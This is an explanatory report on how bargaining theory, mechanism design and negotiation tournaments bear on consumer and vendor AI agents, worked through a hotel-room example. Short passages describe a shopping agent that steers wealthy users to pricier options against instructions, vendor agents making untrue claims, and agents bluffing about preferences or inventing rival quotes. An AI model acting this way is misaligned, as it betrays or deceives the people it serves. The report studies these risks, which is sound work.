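# What automated negotiation research predicts for consumer agents bargaining with vendor agents

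## The bargaining problem when software acts for both sides

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which computer programs make, answer and accept offers on behalf of people or organisations. Economists have had a mathematical theory of bargaining since 1950, and computer scientists have written negotiating programs since the 1990s. For most of that time the programs negotiated only with each other, in simulations. As late as 2017, *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers et al.) reported that truly autonomous negotiators were rarely used in the real world. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make real-world use easier because they can process and reply to a seller's message in ordinary English. Walmart already uses such software to bargain with suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*), and companies now sell shopping agents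 to consumers.

An agent's principal is the person or business it negotiates for. A consumer agent searches, bargains and pays on a buyer's behalf, while a vendor agent answers questions, quotes prices and bargains on a seller's. When both sides delegate, the two programs settle a price that their principals must then accept.

### One room, one price

A hotel lists a room at $220 a night, but a traveller would pay at most $200. Supplying the room costs the hotel $120, and it will stand empty if she doesn't take it. Each side's reservation price is the worst price it would accept, which is $200 for the traveller and $120 for the hotel. The $80 difference is the surplus, which a deal divides between them. If the room is worth v to her, costs c to supply and sells at price p, the traveller gains v − p and the hotel gains p − c, for a total of v − c at any price. At $160, each side gains $40.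 At $190, the traveller gains $10 and the hotel gains $70. At the list price there is no sale and neither side gains anything, so both have a reason to bargain.

Each side's reservation price depends on its outside option, which is what it can get elsewhere. Negotiation teachers call this a BATNA, for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Suppose an equally good hotel nearby offers the traveller a room at $170. The first room is still worth $200 to her, but she has no reason to pay more than $170 for it, so the surplus shrinks to $50. Suppose also that the first hotel is down to its last room and another guest will pay $185. The hotel's minimum is now $185, above her maximum of $170. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching note, calls the distance between the two limits the bargaining range, which here is minus $15. No price suits both sides, so they should not make a deal.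 In *PieArena*, a test of language models on business-school exercises, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) screened out models that failed to walk away from a case of this kind, because a negotiator that always closes will close bad deals.

In practice neither side can do this arithmetic, because the traveller doesn't know what the room costs to supply and the hotel doesn't know what she would pay. Both figures are private information, and only the $220 is public. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that the two bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. Experiments with software usually drop the assumption of full information. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, set up purchases much like the hotel booking, using real products. Both agents receive the retail price, but only the vendor agent receives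 the wholesale cost, and only the consumer agent receives the buyer's budget. The consumer agent is also told not to reveal the budget unless necessary, since revealing a figure like the traveller's $200 would make it easy for the vendor agent to quote $199.

What the agents can do about any of this depends on the protocol, the rules on who may say what, when, and what counts as a binding deal. The general framework in *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes protocols by what the parties may do with an offer. In the simplest, the traveller can only accept or reject the $220. Others allow counter-offers, and some let either side add an issue midway, as when a car salesman includes a year's insurance to close a sale. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the standard arrangement for two parties, the alternating offers protocol, in which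 the agents take turns proposing deals and each can accept the other's proposal instead of making a new one.

The detailed rules of a negotiation matter. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which each side gets six turns, no agent may withdraw a concession, and an illegal offer forfeits the negotiation. Even an agreed price is provisional, because a later matching stage pairs each shipper with at most one carrier and discards the other agreements.

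A strategy is an agent's own rule for acting within a protocol. The traveller's agent might open at $130, raise its bid a little each turn and accept anything under $165. A strategy that does well when offers alternate may be useless when the hotel's price is take-it-or-leave-it.

### Adding a second issue

Bargaining over price alone is distributive, meaning that every dollar one side gains, the other loses. But a hotel booking has other terms, such as cancellation and checkout time. Suppose a traveller's plans might change, so free cancellation is worth $30 to her. It costs the hotel $10 on average because few guests use it. Late checkout is worth only $5 to her because she has a morning train, and it costs the hotel $15 in rearranged cleaning.

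| What the deal includes | Worth to the traveller | Cost to the hotel | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room only | $200 | $120 | $80 |
| Room and free cancellation | $230 | $130 | $100 |
| Room and late checkout | $205 | $135 | $70 |
| Room and both | $235 | $145 | $90 |

If the hotel sells the room alone for $160, each side gains $40. If it adds free cancellation and raises the price to $180, each side gains $50, even though the traveller pays $20 more. Removing an extra can also help both sides. A traveller whose package includes late checkout can give it up for a $10 discount, leaving each side $5 better off. Trading issues to increase the total surplus is called integrative bargaining. Baarslag and colleagues point out that parties who meet repeatedly can also trade over time, conceding now in return for a later concession, even when they are negotiating over a single issue.

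A deal is Pareto efficient if no other possible deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The room alone at $160 is inefficient, because $180 with cancellation is better for both sides. Any acceptable deal with cancellation and without late checkout is efficient whatever its price, since changing the price only moves money between the two sides. A price of $225 is therefore efficient, but it gives the traveller a gain of $5 and the hotel $95, and she would do far better with the inefficient deal at $160.

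Efficiency and division therefore need separate measures. Zhu, Cui and colleagues report the total gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain, and each side's share of that total. By these measures, the $160 deal is 80% efficient and gives the traveller half the gain, while the $225 deal is fully efficient but gives her a twentieth.

With money, two bargainers can choose the trade with the greatest joint gain and divide that gain through a payment. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without cash. Under the bargain Nash derives, Bill gives up a ball worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he has nothing left that Jack values as highly as he does. If they could use cash, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack instead.

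The hotel's agent and the traveller's agent have cash to bargain with, but they don't have the information in the table above. One of them has to reveal that cancellation matters, and if the traveller's agent reveals how much it matters, the hotel's agent may charge $30 for something that costs $10 to provide.

### From the person to the deal

Software with the right aim can still fail the traveller by bargaining badly. It may pay $195 when it could have paid $150, end the talks just before the hotel would have conceded, or never raise cancellation. It may also accept $210 for the bare room, which leaves her worse off than no deal.

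An agent can bargain skilfully for the wrong thing. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study of how people convey their preferences to AI, lists several causes, including preferences that differ from the principal's, technical faults such as mistaken inference, and the principal's inability to put into words what they want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructions to contracts, which can never cover every contingency. Because the goals of today's systems also come from an opaque training process, they conclude that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising.

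The limit in the product experiment of Zhu, Sun and colleagues is a budget, which they liken to an account balance or a spending cap. A budget can be higher than the most the buyer would pay for a particular item. A traveller who has $300 to spend but would pay at most $200 for a room may type in "$300", and her agent's only firm limit would then allow a deal at $290.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a more worrying case, which it calls adversarial delegation. For example, a shopping agent with access to its users' emails and bank statements meets the definition if, unasked or even against instructions, it recommends more expensive options on average to users whose data suggest they are wealthy than to users whose data suggest they are not. In symbols, E[p(r) | wealthy] > E[p(r) | not wealthy], where p(r) is the price of the recommended option. The definition compares inputs with outputs,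 so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the software has intentions.

In 2001, Jennings and colleagues found virtually no work on how a user could tell an agent to negotiate for them, and in 2017 Baarslag and colleagues judged that the problem of eliciting users' preferences was still mostly unaddressed. Eliciting preferences is hard because people tire of answering questions and care about things that are awkward to write down, such as whether they lost face or whether the other side listened.

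An agent should be judged by whether the result serves its principal, and it can sometimes do that better when its preferences differ from the principal's. Hadfield and Koh recall the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that a principal can gain by sending a representative who is less desperate for a deal. For this reason, Liang and Xu distinguish the principal's real cost of delay from the patience that the principal writes into the agent's instructions. A traveller who must book tonight can tell her agent to bargain as though she had a week. Hadfield and Koh also warn that if everyone does this, the surplus may disappear in failed deals.

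### Programmed negotiators and language-model agents

Researchers have used the term "negotiating agent" for two different kinds of software. Programmed negotiators exchange structured offers, such as a price of 180 with cancellation allowed and checkout at 11:00. Each has a utility function, which is a formula that scores every possible deal for its own side, and a strategy that a designer wrote in code or trained on earlier negotiations. Researchers test these agents mainly in a yearly tournament, which Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*. The organisers' page lists a seventeenth edition in Bremen in August 2026 (ANAC, 2026). Entrants do not receive the opponent's utility function, so many build an opponent model, which estimates the other side's preferences, limits or strategy from its behaviour.

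Language-model agents work from written instructions and bargain in ordinary sentences. The buyer in the product experiment of Zhu, Sun and colleagues gets a short text with some background, a goal (the lowest possible price), a constraint (stay within budget) and a few guidelines on manner, but no formula for scoring deals. Even the current offer has to be interpreted, so the experimenters needed another language model to read each round, extract the latest price and decide whether the buyer had accepted. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses a hybrid design that keeps structured moves for offers and adds a parallel channel for talk.

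It is an open question how much of two decades' work on programmed negotiators applies to language models. The economics is the same for both. The traveller's $200, the hotel down the road and the evening deadline do not depend on the software, and the other side can learn much the same from a run of rising bids whether they arrive as data or in prose.

Agents that negotiate in language, however, can do more than exchange offers. Jennings and colleagues described threats, promised rewards and appeals, any of which may be untrue and may still change what the other side will accept. A vendor agent could claim, for example, that three other people are looking at the room, which it could not do if it were limited to prices. Price limits are also less reliable when they are written in a prompt, because an instruction to reject anything above $200 makes refusal likely at best, while a line of code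 enforces the limit every time. A language model's strategy comes from its training and instructions together, without anyone having written it, so it may change when the supplier updates the model.

Liang and Xu compare the same bargain with and without conversation, and de Avila-Armenta and colleagues compare language models with programmed negotiators under the same protocol.

### What each kind of evidence can show

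Evidence about such encounters comes from theory, tournaments, experiments and the observation of systems in use. Theorists work out what ideally rational bargainers would do under stated rules, and researchers can use the results as a benchmark. Liang and Xu, for example, use an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing, to judge how late their agents agree and how they split the surplus. But theoretical conclusions are fragile, and Jennings and colleagues cite the game theorist Ken Binmore's warning that a result for one game may fail once the rules change slightly.

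Tournaments show which strategies do well against many others across many scenarios, but their rankings depend on who entered and on the market the organisers chose. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues object that one-on-one negotiations cannot show how a strategy fares when rivals compete for the same customer or when customers are scarce. Because the organisers give each agent its preferences, a tournament can measure bargaining skill but not whether an agent represents a person faithfully.

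Experiments can establish causes because they can change one thing at a time, such as the model, the prompt or the budget. Those that recruit people to write the instructions can also test how well a person's wishes are preserved when an agent bargains for them. Their weakness is that their conditions differ from those of real sales. Liang and Xu, for example, deliberately leave out the approval steps, cost databases and human sign-off that surround commercial systems. That makes sense for judging a model, but a buyer learns less from the results about a finished product.

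Systems in use involve real money, real guests and whatever safeguards the supplier has installed, but their records don't reveal either side's reservation price. A booking record may show that two agents settled on $165, but it will not show whether the traveller would have paid $200 or the hotel would have accepted $120. Without those figures, nobody can tell who got the better of the deal.

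## What bargaining theory predicts about price, delay and lying

Theorists assume values for the missing figures. Their predictions then depend heavily on how much the two sides know about each other. If the traveller and the hotel know each other's limits, they settle at once and the more patient side gets the better price. If the limits are secret, some deals that would help both sides never happen. If the deadlines are secret, the agents may make no serious offers until one of them runs out of time.

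### Patience sets the price

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyzes two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both players lose by waiting. In the best-known version, a gain loses a fixed fraction of its value with each round of delay. Economists measure a player's patience with a discount factor, usually written δ. A δ of 0.95 means that a dollar gained next round is worth 95 cents now.

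Suppose both sides know about the $80 surplus and about each other's patience, and the hotel proposes first. Let H be the share of the surplus that the hotel gets whenever it is the proposer, T the share that the traveller gets whenever she is, and h and t their patience. If she rejects the hotel's offer, she becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth t × T to her now. The hotel has to offer her that much and has no reason to offer more, so H = 1 − tT. The same reasoning about her proposals gives T = 1 − hH. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

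H = (1 − t) / (1 − ht)

The first proposer's share of the surplus is therefore one minus the other side's patience, divided by one minus the product of the two sides' patience values. If the hotel proposes first, its patience is 0.95 and the traveller's is 0.90, the hotel gets 0.10/0.145, or 69% of the surplus, and the price is about $175. If both are at 0.95, the hotel gets 51% and the price is about $161.

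| Traveller's patience (hotel's is 0.95) | Price | Traveller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $133 | $67 |
| 0.95 | $161 | $39 |
| 0.90 | $175 | $25 |
| 0.80 | $187 | $13 |
| 0.50 | $196 | $4 |

A buyer in a hurry pays more for the same room, however well her agent bargains. Lowering her discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the price by $14. Who makes the first offer matters much less. With a discount factor of 0.90, she pays $172 if her agent opens and $175 if the vendor's agent does.

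Faster software doesn't help the traveller either. If the agents trade offers every second instead of every minute, each loses less value per round and both discount factors move towards 1. The advantage of making the first offer disappears, but the traveller still loses value about twice as fast as the hotel, so the price settles near $174. Telling her agent to feign patience may not help, since a request for a room tonight would show that she is in a hurry.

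The derivation shows that this division is consistent, but not that it is the only one possible. Rubinstein's proof that it is the only one is hard, and Rasmusen (2001) points readers to an easier proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Their proof applies the same two steps to the highest and lowest shares the hotel could get in any equilibrium. Both shares equal the one given by the formula above, so the hotel gets that share in every equilibrium.

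Uniqueness also depends on ruling out empty threats. The hotel could vow never to go below $199, and a traveller who believed the vow would pay that price. Rubinstein's solution excludes vows that a bargainer would not want to keep when the time came, a requirement called subgame perfection. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006), a set of lecture notes, uses the model to show how much the solution depends on this requirement. Software may weaken the requirement, because a hotel that hard-codes a minimum of $190 makes its vow believable if the traveller's agent knows the code is fixed.

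The predicted price also depends on how the model represents the cost of delay. Rubinstein considered a second version in which each round costs a side a fixed sum, which is roughly how a company pays for a language model's messages. If a round costs the hotel one cent and the traveller two, and the hotel proposes first, the hotel takes the entire surplus at a price of $200. If the two costs are swapped, the hotel gets only one cent of the surplus, at a price of $120.01. The direction of this effect, that the side with the lower cost per round gets more of the surplus, is more believable than its size, so it would be foolish to forecast hotel prices from this model.

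In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) model bargaining in which the two sides can act against each other while they disagree. A hotel might, for example, stop holding the room during the talks. Each side's earnings during the talks then depend on both sides' choices, and the model can have many equilibria instead of one.

### Deals lost to private information

Rubinstein's bargainers agree in the first round because neither has anything to find out about the other. But the traveller and the hotel each have a secret price limit. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple protocol for that case, in which each side submits a sealed price and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

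Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $100 and $200, independently of the other's, and both sides know this. In the equilibrium Chatterjee and Samuelson found, both shade their offers. A hotel with cost c asks for two-thirds of c plus $58.33, and a traveller with limit v bids two-thirds of v plus $41.67. If the hotel's cost is $120 and the traveller's limit is $200, the hotel asks $138, she bids $175 and they trade at about $157. But if the cost is $160 and the traveller's limit is $180, the hotel asks $165 and she bids $162, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have given them a combined gain of $20.

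Under these rules, trade happens only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Only 56% of worthwhile deals go through, but the two sides still realise about 84% of the possible gains because the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain.

Better agents can't find the missing deals, because shading is good bargaining. Suppose a traveller has a $200 limit and her agent faces a hotel that always asks exactly its cost. If her agent bids the full $200, she gains $25 on average. If it bids $167, it loses a third of the possible deals but gets better prices on the rest, and her average gain rises to $33. A more skilful agent is more likely to shade, whether it represents the traveller or the hotel.

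Changing the protocol would not help either. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining game can capture every worthwhile deal if the two ranges of possible limits overlap, either side may refuse to take part, and nobody subsidises the trade. Their proof covers all protocols at once using the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any game, one can imagine a machine that asks both principals for their limits, works out what each would have done in the game, and imposes the result. A principal who could gain by lying to the machine could also have gained by playing the original game differently, so the original play would not have been an equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider machines to which principals tell the truth.

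One such machine reproduces the sealed-price game. It blocks any deal in which the reported gap is under $25, and otherwise sets the price at a third of the sum of the two reports, plus $50. Blocking these deals makes honesty each side's best policy if the other is honest, because a traveller who understates her limit risks losing the room. Without that risk, she would understate it. For these evenly spread limits, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised game captures more than 84% of the possible gains from trade. Capturing the rest would require an outsider to pay the two sides about $16.67 a meeting, which equals the average gain from perfect trading.

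The same assumptions allow a comparison with ordinary ways of selling. The averages below include meetings that end without a deal.

| Rule | Possible gains realised | Traveller's average gain | Hotel's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed prices, trade at the midpoint | 84% | $7.03 | $7.03 |
| Fixed price of $150, set in advance | 75% | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Hotel names a final price | 75% | $4.17 | $8.33 |
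| Profit-seeking broker | 50% | $2.08 | $2.08 |

Haggling produces only slightly larger total gains than a price list here. More generally, McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Haggling has a larger effect on how the gains are divided. Moving from the hotel's final price to sealed offers raises the traveller's average gain by $2.86 and cuts the hotel's by $1.30. A hotel that can hold to its list price therefore has little reason to let consumer agents haggle, unless it would otherwise lose them to a competitor.

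The broker in the last row is a company that both sides must trade through. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the broker's most profitable rule. For these limits, it arranges a deal only if the gap is at least $50, charges the traveller the hotel's limit plus $50, and pays the hotel the traveller's limit minus $50. If the traveller's limit is $200 and the hotel's is $120, the traveller pays $170, the hotel receives $150 and the broker keeps $20. On average, the broker earns as much as the two traders gain together. A shopping platform that supplied both agents and faced no rival would have the same incentive to restrict trade.

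The theorem does not hold when both sides already know that a deal makes sense. If every hotel's cost is below $130 and every traveller would pay at least $150, a fixed price of $140 achieves all the possible gains from trade. The theorem can also fail when limits take only a few known values. Suppose a hotel's cost is either $110 or $140 and a traveller's limit is either $100 or $130. The only worthwhile deal is between a hotel with a cost of $110 and a traveller with a limit of $130, and both would accept a price of $120.

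Better information could also remove the loss, but the traveller would not benefit. A vendor agent that worked out her limit from her browsing history would never miss a sale to her, but it would charge her $199.

In the sealed-price game, a failed match is final. If the agents can keep talking, the loss comes from delay instead. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Cramton, 1984) models open-ended talks in which both sides have secrets and neither can commit to an offer. They don't know whether a deal is worth making, so they must first reveal something about their limits, and they often trade only after a delay that reduces the deal's value. Waiting reveals information because it hurts some agents more than others. A hotel with a cost of $180 loses little by holding out for a high price, while one with a cost of $120 puts a large gain at risk.

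### Waiting for the other side to run out of time

In Rubinstein's model, a deal loses value gradually as bargaining continues, but travel plans often have a fixed deadline. Suppose the traveller must book by six o'clock, after which the room is worthless to her. The hotel's agent also has a firm deadline, and neither side knows the other's. Both know they are dividing $80.

At one minute to six she would rather pay $199 than go without, so a hotel that can outlast her has no reason to take less before then. An early compromise doesn't help. If her agent offers $160 at three o'clock, the hotel's agent can treat the offer as evidence of an early deadline, because a buyer with plenty of time would not give away half the surplus. The hotel should then wait. If it accepts instead, her agent learns that the hotel was also short of time and that holding out would have got her a lower price.

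If both agents are perfectly rational, the only equilibrium outcome is that they wait until the first deadline, when the side facing it concedes everything. The price is about $200 if her deadline comes first and about $120 if the hotel's does. If the two are equally likely, her expected gain is $40, the same as from an immediate deal at $160, but she actually gains either about $80 or almost nothing. In most cases, neither her dislike of risk nor her ordinary impatience changes the result, because any offer that reflected them would reveal weakness.

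Revealing her deadline would not change the price between two such agents, since the earlier deadline decides it anyway. But it can hurt her against a less perfect opponent. A hotel's agent might well accept $160 at three o'clock if her deadline could be later than its own. Once it learns that she must book by six and it has until midnight, it has no reason to compromise.

A mediator could save the agents from having to guess each other's deadlines. Each side reports its deadline in confidence, and the side that reports the later one gets the whole surplus, but only when the earlier reported deadline arrives. An agent gains nothing by exaggerating its deadline. If the traveller needs the room by six but claims she can wait until nine, the only extra cases she wins are those in which the deal comes after six, when the room is no use to her. This removes the incentive to lie, but the deal is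 still delayed and the price still gives one side the whole surplus.

Experiments with people contradict the advice to keep deadlines secret. In *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, Gino and Moore varied the time pressure on negotiators, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives were. Negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, whether their alternatives were strong or weak. This is probably because a final deadline ends the talks for both sides, so a person who learns of it starts to hurry too.

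This evidence calls for some caution because other researchers have questioned the data in several of Gino's papers. Her co-authors now publish records of where the data in their joint work came from, including for the related paper *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines* (Gino and Moore, 2008). But Moore had already made the case for this idea as sole author in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (2004).

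Whether a consumer agent should mention its deadline therefore depends on whether it is bargaining with a person or a machine. A human clerk may speed up in response. A vendor agent is closer to the patient opponent in the theory if it can hold a thousand conversations at once and loses nothing by leaving one open until evening. But a vendor agent selling hotel rooms also has a deadline, because an unsold room earns nothing once the night is over.

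### Concession rules and profitable lies

Economists mostly took the protocol as given. In the early 1990s, two computer scientists, Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein, asked which protocol rival companies should choose if each company would then build its own agent to exploit it. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (1996), they wanted rules that lead to efficient deals, need little computing and few messages, and are stable, meaning that no company could gain by switching its agent to a different strategy. Ideally, the rules would also need no central decision-maker and give no agent a special role. These aims can conflict, as one of their best-known protocols shows.

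*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the monotonic concession protocol for two agents. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, an agent may repeat its last proposal or replace it with one the other agent rates higher. The talks succeed when one agent rates the other's proposal at least as highly as its own. They fail if neither agent concedes in a round.

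The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested a rule for which agent should concede. Each agent divides its loss from accepting the other's proposal by its loss if the talks collapsed. The result is the highest risk of collapse at which insisting on its own proposal still makes sense, and the agent with the lower result concedes.

Say the hotel proposes $190 and the traveller $140. The hotel would gain $70 from its own proposal and $20 from hers, so its figure is (70 − 20)/70, or 0.71. She would gain $60 from her own and $10 from the hotel's, so hers is (60 − 10)/60, or 0.83. She has less to lose if the talks collapse, relative to what she is asking for, so the hotel has to concede. Under Zeuthen's rule, it concedes just enough that she has to move next, which in whole dollars means dropping to $179. The figures are now 0.66 for the hotel and 0.65 for the traveller, so she concedes next, raising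 her bid to $142. The agents continue this way until they meet at $160.

They end at $160 because the rule is equivalent to multiplying the two sides' gains under each proposal and having the side whose proposal gives the smaller product concede. The product is 70 × 10 = 700 at $190 and 20 × 60 = 1,200 at $140. It is highest at $160, where it reaches 1,600, and this is also the deal that Nash's theory selects.

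The protocol is efficient but not quite stable. Suppose prices move in steps of $10 and the agents have reached $165 and $155. Their figures are equal, so Zeuthen's rule has both concede, and a coin toss decides between the two prices. A hotel that expects the traveller to concede does better by holding out for a certain $165. If both agents reason this way, there is no deal. Endriss notes that designers can fix this by having agents choose at random at this last step, but then some good deals fail.

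A quicker alternative is to have each agent submit one proposal and adopt the one with the larger product. Both agents then do best to propose $160 immediately, and the result is stable and efficient. But someone has to know both sides' gains to calculate the products. If the hotel claims that the room costs $150 to supply instead of $120, the apparent best price rises to $175, and the hotel makes an extra $15 by lying.

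Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore studied when an agent gains by lying, mainly in problems where agents swap jobs and no money changes hands. Two couriers, for example, might start at the same post office with letters for stops on a circular road. Each would travel eight units to deliver its own letters. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, so each travels four units on average.

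Now the first courier hides a letter for a nearby stop. Its declared trip is only six units long, so nobody can expect it to agree to the full eight-unit round. The second courier ends up with all the declared letters, and the first delivers the hidden one by travelling two units. A weighted lottery over who carries the declared letters removes the advantage of lying. Under the rule of the larger product, the first courier has a three-in-eight chance of carrying them all, and if it doesn't, it must still make the two-unit trip to deliver the hidden letter. Its average travel is now 4.25 units, slightly more than if it had told the truth.

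Couriers can also invent letters. A phantom letter does not exist, so a courier that has to hand it over gets caught, and a large enough penalty removes any gain from the lie. A decoy is a false task that the agent can produce on demand, for instance by scribbling a note to a stranger. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that, with the lottery, agents gain nothing from any of these kinds of lie when the problem is concave, meaning that a new task never adds more work to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. Agents that share database queries meet this condition. Couriers on a general road network do not, and they can gain from decoys even with the lottery.

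The traveller's agent could tell a lie similar to the phantom letter by pretending that she needs late checkout, which is worth only $5 to her, and then giving it up in return for a $10 discount. The hotel's agent can call the bluff by offering late checkout for $16. The traveller's agent must then overpay for something she hardly wants or drop the pretence.

The theorem about concave problems does not carry over to price. It works for the couriers because they know what every route costs and can inspect a letter, but nobody can inspect what a room is worth to a traveller. Myerson and Satterthwaite's mechanism makes honesty about such private values the best policy, but only by ruling out some deals that would benefit both sides.

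Revealing preferences honestly can hurt a negotiator even when there is something to gain from sharing information. In two experiments with people, *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) compared opening offers that concerned only how to divide value with offers that also revealed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issue. Openers had the usual advantage with the first kind of offer, but the second kind backfired because an astute recipient could exploit what it revealed. For example, a hotel that already prefers a traveller to arrive late might charge her for a late arrival after learning that she wants one.

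### Bargainers who miscalculate or forget

For the sealed-price game, these predictions assume that each agent has correct beliefs about the range of the other's limits and expects the other to have worked out the same equilibrium. If the hotel's agent wrongly thinks that most travellers would pay $250, it asks for too much, and more deals fail than the 84% figure implies. Chatterjee and Samuelson themselves questioned whether equilibrium was the right notion for such a game.

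Agents also need time to compute what a deal is worth. Larson and Sandholm, in *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, studied agents that compute the value of a joint plan while negotiating over it, under a deadline that prevents them from finding the best one. Each agent's bargaining strategy therefore includes how long to compute. Similarly, an agent comparing thousands of flight and room combinations may have to answer an offer before it has computed what its alternatives are worth.

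*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) considers a responder whose memory is too poor to tell how many rounds have passed, facing a proposer who can. In one equilibrium, the proposer repeats her favourite offer until the final round and only then considers conceding. The responder sometimes refuses earlier in the hope of the better offer. His poor memory gives him bargaining power he would otherwise lack, but it also causes delay. Language-model agents can lose track of earlier turns in a long exchange, so the result may be relevant to them, though designers would be unwise to make agents forgetful on purpose.

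Laboratory tests, covered later in this report, show how far language models depart from the ideal bargainers the theory assumes. The theory is most useful here for comparisons, such as between hurried and patient buyers, because they don't require agents to follow the theory as closely as exact price predictions do.

### Asking more than one hotel

So far the traveller has bargained with only one hotel. Her agent can query fifty in the time she would take to telephone one, and this makes some of the predictions much weaker.

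If her one fixed alternative is the equally good room nearby at $170, she is guaranteed a gain of $30. In Rubinstein's model, with a patience of 0.90, she would pay the first hotel $175 without the alternative, so having it lowers the price to $170. With a patience of 0.95, she would pay $161 anyway, and the alternative changes nothing because the hotel knows she would be worse off taking it. The alternative therefore caps the price, but it doesn't get her half of the remaining $50 below the cap, as a simple split would suggest.

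She gains more from hotels that compete actively for her booking than from a posted alternative. Suppose her agent asks several equally good hotels for sealed bids, books the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. Each hotel then does best by bidding its true cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid. The economist William Vickrey first analysed this kind of rule. If costs again lie anywhere between $100 and $200 and she would pay up to $200, the average price is $167 with two hotels, $133 with five and $118 with ten.

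With two hotels, she gains $33 on average, and her agent needs no bargaining skill. Equilibrium haggling with one hotel would give her $28. A buyer who can choose among sellers can gain more by finding one more bidder than by using a better negotiator.

Competition also reduces the loss from private information. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, surveys results, beginning with Robert Wilson's in 1985, showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. With many traders, an agent gains little from shading because doing so barely moves the price. Some loss remains when there are only a handful of hotels, particularly if the traveller's limit is low enough that a deal is in doubt.

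Time pressure matters less for the same reason. A hotel that holds out until 5:59 will lose the traveller to a nearby hotel that quoted a fair price at 3:00. Her deadline still weakens her position if her agent has no time left to search or if the town is nearly full.

The one-seller predictions apply in full again whenever the buyer has no other seller to turn to. This can happen on the night of a big concert, when only one room is left. It also happens after she has paid for a non-refundable booking. If she then needs to change the dates, fifty other hotels can't help her, and the hotel's agent can treat her request much as Rubinstein's patient seller would. Fifty sellers that look like separate bidders might also fail to compete if they use the same pricing software.

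Competition on price does little to discourage lies about quality. All the models above assume that both sides know what they are trading. When agents pick the cheapest of fifty quotes, a hotel can win by quoting $118 and leaving out a $40 resort fee. The consumer agent also has an incentive to invent a rival's quote. The vendor agent can counter this by asking for a link to the offer.

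## Tournaments between programmed negotiators

Bargaining theory can predict what a room should cost if both sides reason perfectly, but it rarely gives an agent a usable rule for choosing its next bid. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, wrote such rules for a system at British Telecom, where several departments and outside credit-checkers had to agree on matters such as price, quality and timing to prepare a customer's quote. Faratin and his colleagues assumed that an agent knows neither the other side's preferences nor whether any deal is possible. An agent can't calculate the best bid under those conditions, so they used simple formulas instead. Since 2010, researchers have tested strategies derived from these formulas against each other in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition.

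### Three reasons to concede

The best-known formulas make concessions depend on time:

α(t) = k + (1 − k)(t/T)^(1/β)

Here t is the time elapsed, T is the deadline, and α is how far the agent has moved from one end of its price range towards its reservation price. The constant k sets the first offer. If a traveller's bids can range from $100 to $200, her agent opens at $100 when k is 0 and at $130 when k is 0.3.

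The concession curve depends on β. At β = 1, the agent concedes at a steady rate. Below 1, it holds firm for most of the negotiation and concedes late, a style negotiators call Boulware after a General Electric executive known for firm offers. Above 1, it gives away most of its range early, and researchers call it a conceder.

Suppose the traveller's bid rises from $100 to $200, the hotel's asking price falls from $220 to $120, k is 0 for both, and they share a deadline. If both concede steadily, her bid is 100 + 100(t/T) and the hotel's price is 220 − 100(t/T). They meet at $160 when 60% of the time has passed. If she uses β = 5 and the hotel uses β = 0.2, she is bidding $187 at the halfway point, while the hotel is asking $217. They meet at about $195.

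| Price (share of the time used) | Hotel concedes late (β = 0.2) | Hotel concedes steadily (β = 1) | Hotel concedes early (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller concedes late (β = 0.2) | $160 (90%) | $138 (82%) | $125 (76%) |
| Traveller concedes steadily (β = 1) | $182 (82%) | $160 (60%) | $138 (38%) |
| Traveller concedes early (β = 5) | $195 (76%) | $182 (38%) | $160 (8%) |

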